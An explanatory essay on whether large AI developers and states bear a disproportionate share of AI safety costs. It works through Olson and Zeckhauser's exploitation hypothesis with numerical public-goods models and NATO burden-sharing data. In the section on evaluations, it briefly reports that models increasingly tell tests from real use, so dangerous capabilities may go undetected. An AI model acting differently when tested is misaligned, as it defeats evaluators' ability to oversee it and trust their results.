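# Do the largest AI companies and states pay more than their share of AI safety costs?

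## What the claim says and which costs it concerns

The exploitation hypothesis in economics predicts that when a group pays for something that benefits all its members, the members who value it most, usually the largest, will pay a share of the cost that exceeds their share of the benefit. This is because the others can rely on what the largest members would buy anyway. Economists first applied the hypothesis to military alliances. It may also apply to AI safety, meaning work to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems.

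The puzzle behind the hypothesis concerned the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the alliance of the United States, Canada and a group of mostly European states. In the mid-1960s the United States spent 9.0% of its gross national product on defence, while Luxembourg, the smallest economy in the comparison, spent 1.7%. The American economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, set out to explain gaps of this kind. On the face of it the gap ran the wrong way. The European members sat much nearer the front line and were less able to defend themselves alone, so one might have expected them to give up more of their income. Some commentators credited American moral superiority. Olson and Zeckhauser thought national interest was explanation enough: a small ally already enjoys the protection that a large ally buys for its own sake, and anything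 the small ally adds barely changes how safe it is. (Two countries prove little, and the members between them fall in a much less tidy order.)

### Public goods, free-riding and "exploitation"

A public good is something that is hard to withhold from those who do not pay for it, and using it leaves no less for others. Alliance defence is nearly a public good. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that once NATO was defending France and Germany, the extra cost of defending Belgium against a Soviet attack was negligible.

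They required only one of the two properties, a looser definition than most writers use now. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, require both. They classify a good that does not run out but that people can be shut out of, such as an academic journal, as a club good. The stricter definition matters for AI because it makes a safety test sold by subscription a club good, since the test does not wear out but the company can shut out anyone who does not pay.

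Free-riding means benefiting from a public good while contributing less because others provide it. Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) gives the example of a farmer whose crop would sell for more under an import tariff. The farmer gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the organisation that lobbies for the tariff, and his dues alone will almost certainly not determine whether it is adopted. Free-riding can also be partial, as in the case of Luxembourg, which did spend something on defence.

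Free-riding implies that a group will end up with too little of a public good. The exploitation hypothesis adds that the group's largest members will bear more than their share of the cost. Much of the writing on AI safety asserts only the shortage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of frontier AI companies, describes "a classic free-rider problem": one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, yet each developer is tempted to cut corners and leave most of the cost to its competitors, so all of them will take too little care. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise lists free-riding on others' safety investments among the reasons why measures that would benefit everyone do not happen. Both could be right and the exploitation hypothesis still wrong, because every company, large or small, could underinvest in safety in the same proportion.

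In the 1966 model, the "larger" member is the one that places the higher absolute value on the public good, and national income is only a convenient stand-in for that value. Of two allies with equal incomes, the one more worried about the enemy would pay more than its share of the benefit. By the same logic, a mid-sized AI company whose whole business depends on public trust in AI might count as "larger" than a conglomerate for which AI is a sideline.

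"Exploitation" here means a disproportion between what different parties sacrifice and what they receive, and it isn't an accusation. Olson (1965) introduced the word in this setting in *The Logic of Collective Action*. In a footnote, he regretted its moral overtones but kept it because people commonly use it for any such disproportion. Whether free-riding is wrong is a separate question, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* assigns to moral philosophy. The two questions can have different answers in practice. Olson and Zeckhauser cite a Yale thesis by Jacques van Ypersele de Strihou, who judged NATO's burdens by Britain's progressive tax rates. By that standard, the larger European members paid more than was fair and the small members less, but the United States, with its high income per head, paid about the right amount.

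### Two claims about AI

Applied to AI safety, the hypothesis splits into a claim about companies and a claim about states.

The claim about companies is that the largest AI developers bear a larger share of the cost of shared safety work than they receive of its benefit, and that smaller developers contribute less because they can use the work of the largest. The claim about states is that those with the most at stake in AI, chiefly the United States and China, pay more than their share for public testing, research and international assessment, and that other states contribute less because they can rely on the results.

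Evidence that the largest companies pay more than their share is weak evidence that the largest states do, and vice versa. A company can keep its findings secret and has to justify the expense to its investors. A state pays out of taxes and may fund an institute for prestige or industrial policy. The hypothesis could plausibly hold for one group and fail for the other.

The answer matters to anyone negotiating over who pays for AI safety. Chinese and Western scientists have called for international funds to support independent research on AI safety and verification, and a United Nations advisory body has recommended a global fund for AI. The UN Secretary-General has also sent the General Assembly a study of voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). If the hypothesis holds,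 small contributors hold back because it is in their interest, and appeals to fairness will not persuade them to contribute more. Olson and Zeckhauser expected American appeals for "fair" shares to be divisive and recommended changing the incentives instead, for example by fixing the percentage of each extra expense that every member pays. If the largest companies or states pay no more than their share of the benefit, a scheme to relieve them would be unnecessary.

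### The companies, states and research groups involved

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Smaller developers and developers of open-weight models are behind these companies. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine how the model behaves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. Some developers of open-weight models are nevertheless large companies. Meta and Alibaba have both released such models, and both are far bigger than OpenAI or Anthropic by revenue. Anyone testing the claim about companies therefore has to specify what kind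 of size they mean.

Among states, the United States and China lead in AI development, but they are strategic rivals, which NATO's members were not. Britain, Japan and South Korea each have an AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks (Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute). Many more states mainly use AI that companies elsewhere have built, and some hardly use it yet. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A government with few AI users may place little value on safety work today, even though a catastrophic failure would affect its citizens too.

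Neither claim clearly covers independent research groups. These include university laboratories, non-profits and small firms that study or test AI models without training frontier models themselves, such as Mila in Montreal, Apollo Research and Palisade Research. Donors, governments and sometimes AI companies pay for such work, so it can be hard to say whose contribution it is.

### What they pay for

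Five kinds of contribution are at issue.

| Contribution | Typical payers | Who else benefits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published safety research | Frontier developers, universities, independent groups, public funders | Any developer able to apply the findings; governments; users |
| Released safety tools, such as content filters, monitoring software and test suites | Developers and independent groups | Mostly developers without the staff to build their own, and their users |
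| Model evaluations | The model's developer, state institutes, independent testers | Customers and governments; other developers, if the tester publishes the method |
| State institutes | National taxpayers | Developers whose models the institute tests; other states that use its findings |
| International scientific assessments | Governments and institutes that staff and host them | Any government, above all those with few experts of their own |

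The inputs to safety research are ordinary private goods, since a researcher or chip that one laboratory is using is not available to another. The findings are harder to keep private. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. A company may keep a new technique to itself for a time, but the knowledge tends to spread because researchers in the field often release preprints and code openly. Whoever paid for the research then bears the whole cost but cannot keep the benefit to themselves. The Singapore document is more optimistic, arguing that sharing much of what researchers learn often serves every party with little or no competitive disadvantage. It makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property, which could be a large exception for a frontier developer.

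An evaluation produces a test, which any developer can reuse once it is public, and a result for a particular model, which mostly matters to that model's developer, its customers and the governments that worry about it. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Good tests are therefore probably getting more valuable and more expensive to make.

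International assessments come closest to the textbook public good. Governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England mandated the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 100 experts guided the 2026 edition, over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, and staff at Britain's institute and at Mila ran the secretariat. Anyone can read the report for free, so a ministry in Rwanda gets the same text as one in London.

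The table leaves out the work a developer does to make its own models safe. That work also protects other companies if one disaster could turn the public against the whole industry. But it improves the developer's product too, and outsiders can rarely tell how much of the cost is for safety.

### AI safety as a "global public good"

Several groups applied the language of public goods to AI in 2024, but they did not all mean the same thing. In September, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a statement in Venice on the need to "recognize AI safety as a global public good". Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang attended, according to Nathan Gardels's Noema article *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. A Chinese report released in Shanghai that July had already put the idea in its title, and emphasized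 shared capacity to govern AI. The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI used the term for pooled scientific knowledge, and the Manhattan Declaration, signed by 21 researchers and policy specialists, used it for AI itself. Only the Venice and Shanghai texts are directly about safety. The Singapore document's call for companies and countries to collaborate "for the global public good" seems to use the phrase in its everyday sense of the common welfare.

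The fullest treatment is a March 2025 paper by Blomquist and fifteen colleagues. Their partner organisations were the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Concordia AI, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore. The paper makes the familiar economic argument that markets will supply too little safety because a company pays for its own safety measures but cannot capture all the benefits. States and research institutions are also tempted to let others pay.

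Their point about unequal responsibility is more distinctive. A handful of companies and states build the most advanced AI and have disproportionate power to make it safe, while the consequences of failure would fall on everyone. Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling safety a *global* good could obscure this difference, since it is easy to neglect a duty that everyone shares. They insist that broad cooperation must not make the leading companies and states less accountable. They draw on climate negotiations, where developing countries feared that emissions limits would hold back their growth and the parties settled on the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Developing countries may have similar fears about AI safety requirements.

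This argument is about what the largest companies and states *ought* to pay, and it uses a different standard from Olson's. A frontier developer could pay a larger share of the costs than it receives of the benefit, as the exploitation hypothesis predicts, and still pay less than it owes as a main source of the risk.

The authors come closest to Olson's prediction when they use another of his ideas, the "privileged group", in which some actor gains enough from a public good to provide it regardless of what the others do. They suggest that great powers might provide AI safety in this way, for instance by enforcing standards that mainly serve themselves, but that acting alone could also contribute to a race between them. They give no figures on how much each actor spends.

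## Why the largest member of a group pays more than its share

Olson's idea of the privileged group explains why anyone pays for a public good at all. In 1966, he and Zeckhauser modeled how much each member pays. They assumed that every member pursues its own interest and chooses its own contribution, taking the others' contributions as given. Economists call the outcome a Nash equilibrium, a set of contributions in which no member would want to change its own as long as the others keep to theirs.

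In the summer of 1965, Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser were at the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the US Defense Department. Their task was to find an argument that would get American allies to spend more on the common defence. They concluded instead that the United States was getting about as much help as it should expect. Zeckhauser (2015), in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, recalled that this answer was "extremely disappointing to our superiors".

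### An example with two allies

The argument is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose two allies, Big and Small, share a common defence. A unit of defence costs 1 (say, a billion dollars) whichever of them buys it, and both enjoy the whole amount, G. Each member's net gain is

v ln(G) − what the member pays

where v is the value the member places on defence, 6 for Big and 2 for Small, and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm makes each extra unit worth less than the last. When the allies have G units, one more is worth about v/G to a member, which is its marginal benefit. The marginal cost is always 1. A member keeps buying while its marginal benefit is above the marginal cost and stops when the two are equal, at G = v.

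Acting alone, then, Big would buy 6 units and Small would buy 2. If they became allies and kept buying those amounts, they would share 8 units. But the last unit would be worth only 0.75 to Big and 0.25 to Small, and it costs 1, so both would want to cut back. Big stops cutting once the total falls to 6, while Small wants to keep cutting as long as the total is above 2. The only stable outcome is that Big pays for 6 units and Small pays nothing, although Small gets a quarter of the benefit. Olson and Zeckhauser reached the same result with a diagram of two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis.

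The two allies also end up with too little defence. A unit is worth 8/G to both together, so the efficient total is 8. Big stops at 6 because it ignores what the seventh and eighth units would be worth to Small.

Olson had given the general rule a year earlier in *The Logic of Collective Action*. A member buys until its own fraction of the group's marginal benefit equals the marginal cost. Big's fraction is three quarters, so it stops when G is 6, where three quarters of 8/G equals 1. The rule implies that larger groups fall further short of the efficient total. A third ally just like Small would raise the efficient total to 10 and leave the actual total at 6. The rule also implies that unequal groups come closer to the efficient total, because the largest member buys more. If the two allies valued defence at 4 each, they would buy only 4 units between them, but if the values were 7 and 1,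 the larger ally would buy 7.

### Why a small gap in income becomes a large gap in contributions

Small pays nothing in this example because of the simplifying assumption that Big's demand for defence does not depend on how much it has already spent. A real government that has spent heavily on defence is more reluctant to spend the rest of its budget on it, while an ally that gets its defence free has more to spend on everything, including defence. Olson and Zeckhauser thought these income effects were probably very important in practice, partly because governments find it hard to raise taxes far above customary levels.

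A standard way to include them is a Cobb-Douglas function. For example, each member's welfare could be x^0.6 × G^0.4, where x is the money it keeps for other purposes and G is the public good. The 0.4 weight on the public good means that a member acting alone would spend 40% of its income on defence. If Big has an income of 120 and Small has an income of 100, Big would spend 48 alone and Small would spend 40.

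In an alliance, each member can treat its ally's defence spending as an addition to its own income. Suppose Big has an income of 120, Small has 100, and each wants total defence to equal 40% of its own income plus its ally's spending. If Small contributes 17.5, Big in effect has 137.5 and wants 55 units of defence, so it contributes the remaining 37.5. Small then also has 137.5 in effect and wants the same 55 units, so its 17.5 is exactly what it wants to contribute, and neither member has a reason to change.

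Big's income is only 20% higher than Small's, but it contributes more than twice as much. Big gives 31% of its income and Small gives 17.5%. The total is again too low, since the efficient level of defence for these two would be 88.

*Olson's exploitation hypothesis in a public good economy* (Buchholz and Sandler, 2016) gives a short proof of why the gap widens. Two contributors with the same preferences and costs, enjoying the same amount of defence, must end up with the same amount of money for everything else. If Big had more left over than Small, it would value another unit of defence more highly than Small does and would still be buying. Here both keep 82.5, so Big must contribute 20 more than Small, which is the whole difference between their incomes. The two therefore end up equally well off, even though Big has the higher income.

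The effect is stronger when the public good takes up a small part of the budget, as most public goods do. If the weight on defence were 0.1 instead of 0.4, Big would spend 12 and Small, with an income only a sixth lower, would spend nothing. Small allies do spend money on defence, so either something besides this mechanism must affect their spending or their preferences must differ.

Moving money between the members does not help either. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) proved in *On the private provision of public goods* that a small redistribution among contributors leaves their total contribution unchanged. If Big handed 10 to Small, each would have 110 and contribute 27.5. Small would pay more and Big less, but they would still have 55 units of defence.

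### What counts as "large"

In the Cobb-Douglas case the larger member is the richer one, but only because the two have identical preferences. Olson and Zeckhauser listed several things besides income that affect how much a country values defence. A country on the enemy's border may value it more than one further away, and a country with long frontiers needs a bigger army. A crowded country has more to fear from bombs and missiles.

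The richest member of a group can even contribute the least if it values the public good less than the others do. Buchholz and Sandler give an example with three members whose incomes are 1, 2 and 3. When all three have the same preferences, they contribute 0, 1/3 and 4/3. But when the poorest cares most about the public good and the richest cares least, they can contribute 2/5, 1/5 and 0, so the richest free rides on the other two.

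Differences in cost can have the same effect, since a member that produces the good cheaply has more reason to produce it. In the two-ally example, Small would take over the whole job only if it could produce defence at less than a third of Big's cost. Olson and Zeckhauser doubted that cost differences between allies were usually big enough to outweigh differences in how much the allies valued defence. They also saw no reason why costs should vary systematically with valuation.

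This makes the hypothesis harder to test. If a rich member pays little, a defender of the model can always reply that it must not value the good very much. Buchholz and Sandler explain the high military spending of Greece and Turkey in this way, citing the old grievances between the two countries. The explanation is plausible, but it came after the spending figures. Without a measure of valuation that is independent of contributions, almost any pattern of payments could fit the model.

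### When all extra income goes to the public good

When Big spends more on defence, Small cuts its own spending, because Big's spending works like extra income for Small, which would rather use some of it for other things. A country that would spend any extra income entirely on defence has no reason to cut back. Olson and Zeckhauser called defence a "superior good" in such cases and expected this in all-out war or at times of exceptional insecurity.

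Suppose that Big has an income of 120 and Small has an income of 100. Each needs half its income to keep civilians fed and housed, and puts the rest into a war. Big spends 60 and Small spends 50, so their burdens are equal as a share of income, and neither would spend less if the other spent more.

Olson and Zeckhauser's historical example was Britain in the Second World War. Between 1941 and 1944 the United States mobilised and steadily strengthened the Allied side, yet the British war effort held steady or grew. This is the opposite of what free-riding would predict, though it is only one country in one war. Olson and Zeckhauser found no equivalent exception to the prediction that an alliance will spend too little in total. Even when no member cuts back, each still ignores what its spending is worth to the others.

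### When contributors also get private benefits

A country's military forces can serve purposes that its allies do not share. The troops Portugal raised to suppress the independence movement in Angola, then its colony, may also have strengthened NATO. Economists call such spending a joint product because it benefits the spender privately and also provides a public good.

Suppose that in the first example, with values of 6 and 2, Small also gains ln(g) from its own contribution g, perhaps because its army helps keep order at home. One more unit is now worth 2/G + 1/g to Small. Big still buys until the total reaches 6, so Small's marginal benefit is 1/3 + 1/g, which equals the marginal cost of 1 when g is 1.5. Small therefore pays 1.5 (25%) and Big pays 4.5 (75%), which matches their shares of the common benefit.

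The exact match between costs and benefits depends on the numbers. If Small's private gain were twice as strong, it would pay 3, half of the total cost, which is more than its share. A researcher who finds costs in proportion to benefits therefore can't rule out an incentive to free-ride, because private benefits may have offset it.

In this example Small's spending does not add to the common defence, because Big cuts its own by the same 1.5. If Big had a private gain of the same kind, the total would rise to about 7.2. Olson and Zeckhauser expected private benefits to enlarge an alliance's forces. They concluded that allies who distrust each other, or have quarrels of their own, may contribute more than allies in complete agreement, which they called paradoxical. They accepted that suspicion makes coordination worse and that enough of it would ruin any organisation, but they asked how much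 smaller the armies of NATO's small members would be without their "private fears and quarrels".

The same reasoning would apply to a company whose safety research also makes its product easier to sell.

### When members share the cost of each extra unit

In the discussion so far, each member pays the full cost of whatever it adds. Under marginal cost sharing, every member instead pays a fixed percentage of the cost of each additional unit. NATO financed its common pipelines and supply depots this way.

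Suppose Big pays 75% of the cost of every unit and Small pays 25%. Big wants more defence until 6/G falls to 0.75, and Small wants more until 2/G falls to 0.25. Both are true at G = 8, so both allies want the efficient amount.

Each ally's share of the cost has to match its share of the benefit. If the allies split the cost of each unit equally, Big would want 12 units and Small would want only 4. Olson pointed out that in a voluntary group, the member whose share of the cost exceeds its share of the benefit will stop first, so any split that doesn't match the benefits produces too little. He compared this to a farm where the landlord and the tenant divide the crop but the tenant alone buys the fertiliser. The tenant stops buying when his part of the extra crop no longer covers the cost, even though the whole extra crop would.

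But Small has little reason to accept the 75:25 arrangement, which would leave it worse off even though the pair as a whole would gain. Small was getting 6 units free, and it would now pay for 2 units to raise the total from 6 to 8.

Olson and Zeckhauser mention a way around this in the RAND version of their article. The members have to divide only the cost of the last units in proportion to their shares of the benefit, and they can divide the cost of the earlier units however they like. So Big could keep paying for the first 6 units and share only the cost of the next 2.

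| Arrangement | Total defence | Big pays | Small pays | Big's net gain | Small's net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each decides alone | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.75 | 3.58 |
| 75:25 from the first unit | 8 | 6 | 2 | 6.48 | 2.16 |
| Big buys 6, then 75:25 | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 4.98 | 3.66 |

Both members prefer the last arrangement to deciding alone, and both want exactly 8 units. But Big now pays 94% of the cost for 75% of the benefit. Marginal cost sharing can therefore end the shortage without ending the exploitation, and ending both would require some other way to win Small's consent. Olson and Zeckhauser wrote that such schemes could solve the problem of too little provision, but only that they might reduce the disproportion.

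In *Lindahl vs. Cournot Nash*, Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004) studied the same obstacle with income effects included. They compared voluntary contributions with a scheme that the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed in 1919, in which each member's share of the cost equals its share of the marginal benefit. A member whose share of the cost falls under the scheme always gains. If its share rises, it gets more of the public good but pays more, and may lose overall. In their two-country example, which uses a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, both countries gain only if each has between 4/9 and 5/9 of their joint income.

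The allies with incomes of 120 and 100 fall just on the side of such a line where one of them loses. Under Lindahl's scheme Big would pay 48 and Small 40, giving them the efficient 88 units, but Small would be very slightly worse off than when it contributed 17.5. But Buchholz and colleagues found that when there are many countries, the shortage under voluntary contributions is so severe that everyone is likely to gain from ending it, unless incomes are extremely unequal.

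### Why small members have the bargaining advantage

In the model, each member takes the others' contributions as given, so there is no bargaining. Olson and Zeckhauser argued that bargaining usually favours the small members, even though the largest could threaten to withdraw its protection unless the others paid more.

An alliance treaty binds its members for a period of years but does not usually fix how they will share the costs. Once the large member has signed, it loses its best threat, which is to refuse to defend an ally that pays too little. It may have had no real choice even before signing. A common enemy would grow stronger by conquering a small neighbour, so the large country has reason to defend that neighbour with or without a treaty.

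Olson and Zeckhauser took two further points from an unpublished paper by the political scientist Klaus Knorr. A large country values the alliance's forces more than a small one does, so it loses more by withholding its contribution. It also has less to gain from bargaining, because a small ally can add only a little to those forces, while the large country can add a lot.

The two-ally example supports the conclusion but not quite the reasoning. If Big could bind itself to pay nothing, Small would buy 2 units for itself. Big would save 6 but lose so much protection that its net gain would fall from 4.75 to 4.16. Carrying out the threat would therefore leave Big worse off, so Small can ignore it. But Small would suffer far more than Big, with its net gain falling from 3.58 to −0.61, and a nervous government in its position might well give in. Olson says the large member suffers more, but he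 counts only the protection it loses, not the money it saves.

The threat is more credible when the members are closer in size. Varian (1989), in *Sequential Provision of Public Goods*, analysed two contributors who move one after the other instead of at the same time. He found that the group may end up with less of the good if the one who values it more moves first, because the first mover can commit to a low contribution and leave the other to pay. If Big valued defence at 3 instead of 6, it would do better to commit to paying nothing, since Small would then buy 2 units that Big could enjoy free. The total would fall from 3 units to 2. With these preferences, the tactic stops being worthwhile once Big values defence about 2.7 times as much as Small does. So the bargaining weakness that Olson and Zeckhauser described mainly affects a clearly dominant member, as the United States was in NATO.

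Zeckhauser later accepted that the largest member could press its partners to pay more, and thought this would work best when the sums were small and appeals for everyone to contribute were more persuasive. A small ally may also contribute by giving way on policy in return for a larger one paying more, and this contribution does not appear in any budget.

### Why appeals to fairness fail

Olson and Zeckhauser declined to conclude that small allies ought to pay more. They argued that a purely logical model cannot support a moral conclusion, because any judgement about who should pay depends on a prior judgement about how income should be distributed between countries. They used payment in proportion to benefits only as a standard of comparison and did not recommend it.

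They also thought that people who made moral appeals misunderstood the cause of the problem. In the model, Big pays 6 and Small pays nothing because they value the good differently, not because Big is generous and Small is selfish. Both follow the same rule and stop when another unit is not worth its cost to them. If they swapped valuations, Small would pay 6 and Big would pay nothing. An appeal to Small's conscience changes neither its marginal benefit nor its marginal cost.

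This conclusion depends on the assumption that governments act purely from national interest. A government that cares about its reputation, or whose voters dislike being called free riders, gets a private benefit from contributing, and an appeal to fairness could increase that benefit. Elsewhere in the article, Olson and Zeckhauser noted that members of the United Nations might lose prestige if they failed to pay their assessed contributions, and that a small ally could gain prestige cheaply by paying more towards NATO's pipelines and depots. Moral pressure may therefore have more effect than they said, at least where the amounts are modest.

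They themselves hoped that changing the rules would help, partly through marginal cost sharing, which the economist Thomas Schelling had proposed earlier. Under this system, a country with a 10% share would know that its allies would add nine dollars for every dollar it agreed to spend.

Olson and Zeckhauser also proposed merging members into a union, which would count all its members' benefits when deciding how much to buy. If Big and Small became one country, it would value defence at 8 and buy 8 units. They thought that even a union of NATO's smaller members would help, because its people would have more reason to contribute. In the example, two countries like Small would together value defence at 4 and would still leave everything to Big. Four of them would value it at 8, more than Big does, and would pay for all of the defence while Big paid nothing. Income effects would make the change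 less abrupt. Zeckhauser saw something similar in climate policy. He expected that the European Union's members would have promised smaller total emissions cuts if each had negotiated alone.

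## What sixty years of defence spending data show

If the model is right, the alliance members with the largest economies should also spend the largest percentages of their income on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser tested this prediction on NATO, then looked for the same pattern in the United Nations and in foreign aid.

### The 1966 tests

Among 14 NATO members in 1964, those with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of gross national product (GNP) on defence. The rank correlation between GNP and that share was 0.490, on a scale where +1 means the two rankings are identical and −1 means they are exactly opposite. If size and defence share were unrelated, a positive correlation this strong would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Figures for 1960 from another source gave a correlation of 0.635. Income per head did not explain the pattern, since members with higher incomes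 per head spent, if anything, slightly smaller shares on defence.

This result depends heavily on a few countries. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7% of its national product on defence, a larger share than any member except the United States. Without Portugal, the correlation is 0.73. But the United States ranked first and Luxembourg last in both economic size and share spent on defence, and without those two the correlation among the other 12 members is only 0.19.

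A committee of experts sets each UN member's assessment, so Olson and Zeckhauser compared what members paid in 1961 with what they owed. Across 97 members, the correlation between national product and the fraction paid was 0.404, and a correlation that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. They found this striking because members in arrears risk losing membership rights as well as prestige. Poverty may explain part of the correlation, since many small members were also poor and may have fallen behind because they were short of money, not because they meant to free-ride.

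The evidence on foreign aid was mixed. In one dataset, for 1960, the correlation between a donor's national income and the share of it given as aid was 0.770. In another, for 1962, it was 0.439 across 12 donors, below the 0.506 needed for significance at the 5% level. Unlike the first, the second dataset marked down loans to reflect the interest the donor could have earned at home. Olson and Zeckhauser left the question open. They suspected that private motives were important, because donors often concentrated their aid on their past or present colonies.

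### Who paid for the pipelines

The most informative test concerned NATO's infrastructure, the pipelines and depots that members financed through marginal cost sharing. Under this arrangement, the model predicts that large members need not pay more than their share.

Smaller members tended to spend a larger share of their income on infrastructure than larger ones did, the reverse of the pattern for defence as a whole. The correlation between national income and that share was −0.538. In 1960 the United States had 63% of the members' combined national income and 74% of their military budgets, but paid only 37% of the infrastructure bill. Norway had about 0.5% of the income and 0.3% of the military budgets, but paid 2.2% of the bill.

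This is better evidence than the 0.490 correlation, because the same countries behaved differently under different rules. General American enthusiasm for defence, or general Norwegian reluctance, could not explain both results. But marginal cost sharing explains only why the positive correlation disappeared, not why it turned negative. Olson and Zeckhauser attributed that to private benefits, including the cheap prestige. The facilities were also all in continental Europe, where they earned the host countries foreign currency and eventually became their property. The test cannot separate the effect of the cost-sharing rule from that of these benefits.

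The distinction between the two kinds of funding also resolved an apparent disagreement. In 1963, the economists Irving Kravis and Michael Davenport concluded that there was little basis for the feeling that the United States paid a disproportionate share of the costs of international cooperation. They had looked mainly at bodies such as the Universal Postal Union, whose members usually pay fixed percentages of the costs. Olson and Zeckhauser replied that their model predicted this result for such bodies.

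### The pattern fades after 1966

The NATO correlation did not last, according to the later studies reviewed in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010* (Sandler and Shimizu, 2014). Bruce Russett found a significant correlation for 1950–1967, but it weakened after 1961. Todd Sandler and John Forbes found one for 1960–1966, but from 1967 to 1975 they found one only in 1973. Later studies extended the record to 1999 and found no significant rank correlation after 1973.

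Sandler and his co-authors attribute the change to a new military strategy. In the 1950s and early 1960s NATO relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation, which protected every member at once. In 1967 it officially adopted "flexible response", under which it might meet a limited attack with conventional forces. Troops on a country's own border protect that country more than they protect distant allies. Defence therefore became more of a joint product, and small members had more reason to pay for their own defence.

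The explanation fits the model, but Russett's correlation began to weaken several years before the official change. Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, also doubt that the type of weapon matters so much, because a superpower that can protect itself better may be more willing to defend its allies, in which case its protective weapons benefit them too. They also describe a regression study by John Oneal and Paul Diehl in which the effect of country size fell from 0.21 before 1968 to 0.05 afterwards but remained statistically significant. So the pattern may have persisted but become too weak for a rank correlation to detect.

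Sandler and Forbes also compared each ally's share of NATO's costs with its share of the benefits, a test closer to the definition of exploitation. Benefits can't be observed directly, so they estimated each ally's share by averaging its shares of NATO's total GDP, population and exposed borders (coasts and frontiers with non-members). The shares of costs and benefits matched better in 1975 than in 1960. Later studies found no significant mismatch in the years they tested up to 1999, except in 1985, at the height of the Reagan administration's military build-up.

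### A disputed return

Sandler and Shimizu returned to the question after US defence secretary Robert Gates complained in 2011 that NATO had split into members that bore the burdens and members that only enjoyed the benefits. For 1999–2009 they found almost no sign that large allies spent higher shares of GDP on defence. The simple correlation between an ally's GDP and the share it spent never exceeded 0.19. In 2010 it rose to 0.27, which was still not significant. With GDP per head held constant, it was 0.36, and a correlation of that size had a 6% probability of arising by chance. They called this the first hint of exploitation in almost 35 years, although their own results with GDP per head held constant were at least as strong in 2004 and 2005.

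The jump in 2010 came mostly from cuts by poorer members. The table gives military spending as a percentage of GDP. The figures for the first two years are World Bank data from Sandler and Shimizu, and those for 2019 are from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

| Member | 2009 | 2010 | 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 4.71 | 4.60 | 3.4 |
| United Kingdom | 2.68 | 2.55 | 1.7 |
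| France | 2.43 | 2.37 | 1.9 |
| Germany | 1.37 | 1.41 | 1.3 |
| Poland | 2.02 | 1.78 | 2.0 |
| Estonia | 2.29 | 1.75 | 2.1 |
| Latvia | 2.63 | 1.15 | 2.0 |
| Lithuania | 1.74 | 1.19 | 2.0 |

Latvia more than halved its share in one year, just after the financial crisis. A shortage of government money seems a more likely reason than a sudden decision to rely on the United States.

Two studies of the following years reached conflicting conclusions. Kim and Sandler (2020), in *NATO at 70*, found "clear evidence" that small, poor allies exploited large, rich ones throughout 2011–2017. They argued that Russian nationalism, terrorism and civil wars abroad had made defence more of a public good again. Pedersen, Ohrt and Svendsen (2023), in *Free riding in NATO after the Rise of Russia*, found no evidence from 2009–2019 that the size of a member's economy determines its defence share.

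The second study's results depend heavily on which variables are held constant. With none held constant, Pedersen and colleagues found a significant correlation only in 2012, at 0.40. When they held GDP per head constant, the correlation was significant in 2010–2015 and 2017, which includes six of Kim and Sandler's seven years. When they also held exposed borders constant, it was not significant in any year.

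Whether researchers should hold borders constant is debatable. A long border gives a country a private reason to arm, and removing that influence isolates the effect of size. But borders also partly explain why some members value the alliance more than others, and in the model, a "large" member is one that values the alliance more. Holding borders constant may therefore remove part of the effect researchers are looking for.

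The choice of significance test matters too. Olson and Zeckhauser used a one-tailed test, which looks only for a positive correlation. This was reasonable because their model predicted one. Sandler and Shimizu's probabilities correspond to a two-tailed test, which requires a stronger correlation to reach significance. Under that test, the original correlation of 0.490 would not have been significant at the 5% level.

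Pedersen and colleagues found that the simple correlation between size and defence share had fallen to 0.01 by 2019. Yet they also calculated, using Sandler and Forbes's averaging method, that the United States bore 71% of NATO's military spending that year and received 31% of the benefits. Averaged over 2009–2019, every other member received a larger share of the benefits than it paid of the costs.

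The benefit shares are rough estimates, however. Canada received 22% of NATO's benefits on this measure, mostly because of its long northern coast. Sandler and Shimizu added terrorist attacks to the average, and Greece's share rose from 5% in 2009 to 13% in 2010, although Greek citizens probably did not value NATO more than twice as much a year later.

### Why high spending does not prove that others free-ride

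A more basic problem with counting all American military spending as a contribution to NATO is that some of it serves other purposes. Plümper and Neumayer compare the United States with Denmark. The United States had troops in 150 countries and operated roughly 80% of the world's aircraft carriers, while Denmark's strategic interests barely extended beyond the North Atlantic and north-western Europe. The United States would therefore spend a larger share of its income on defence than Denmark even if NATO did not exist.

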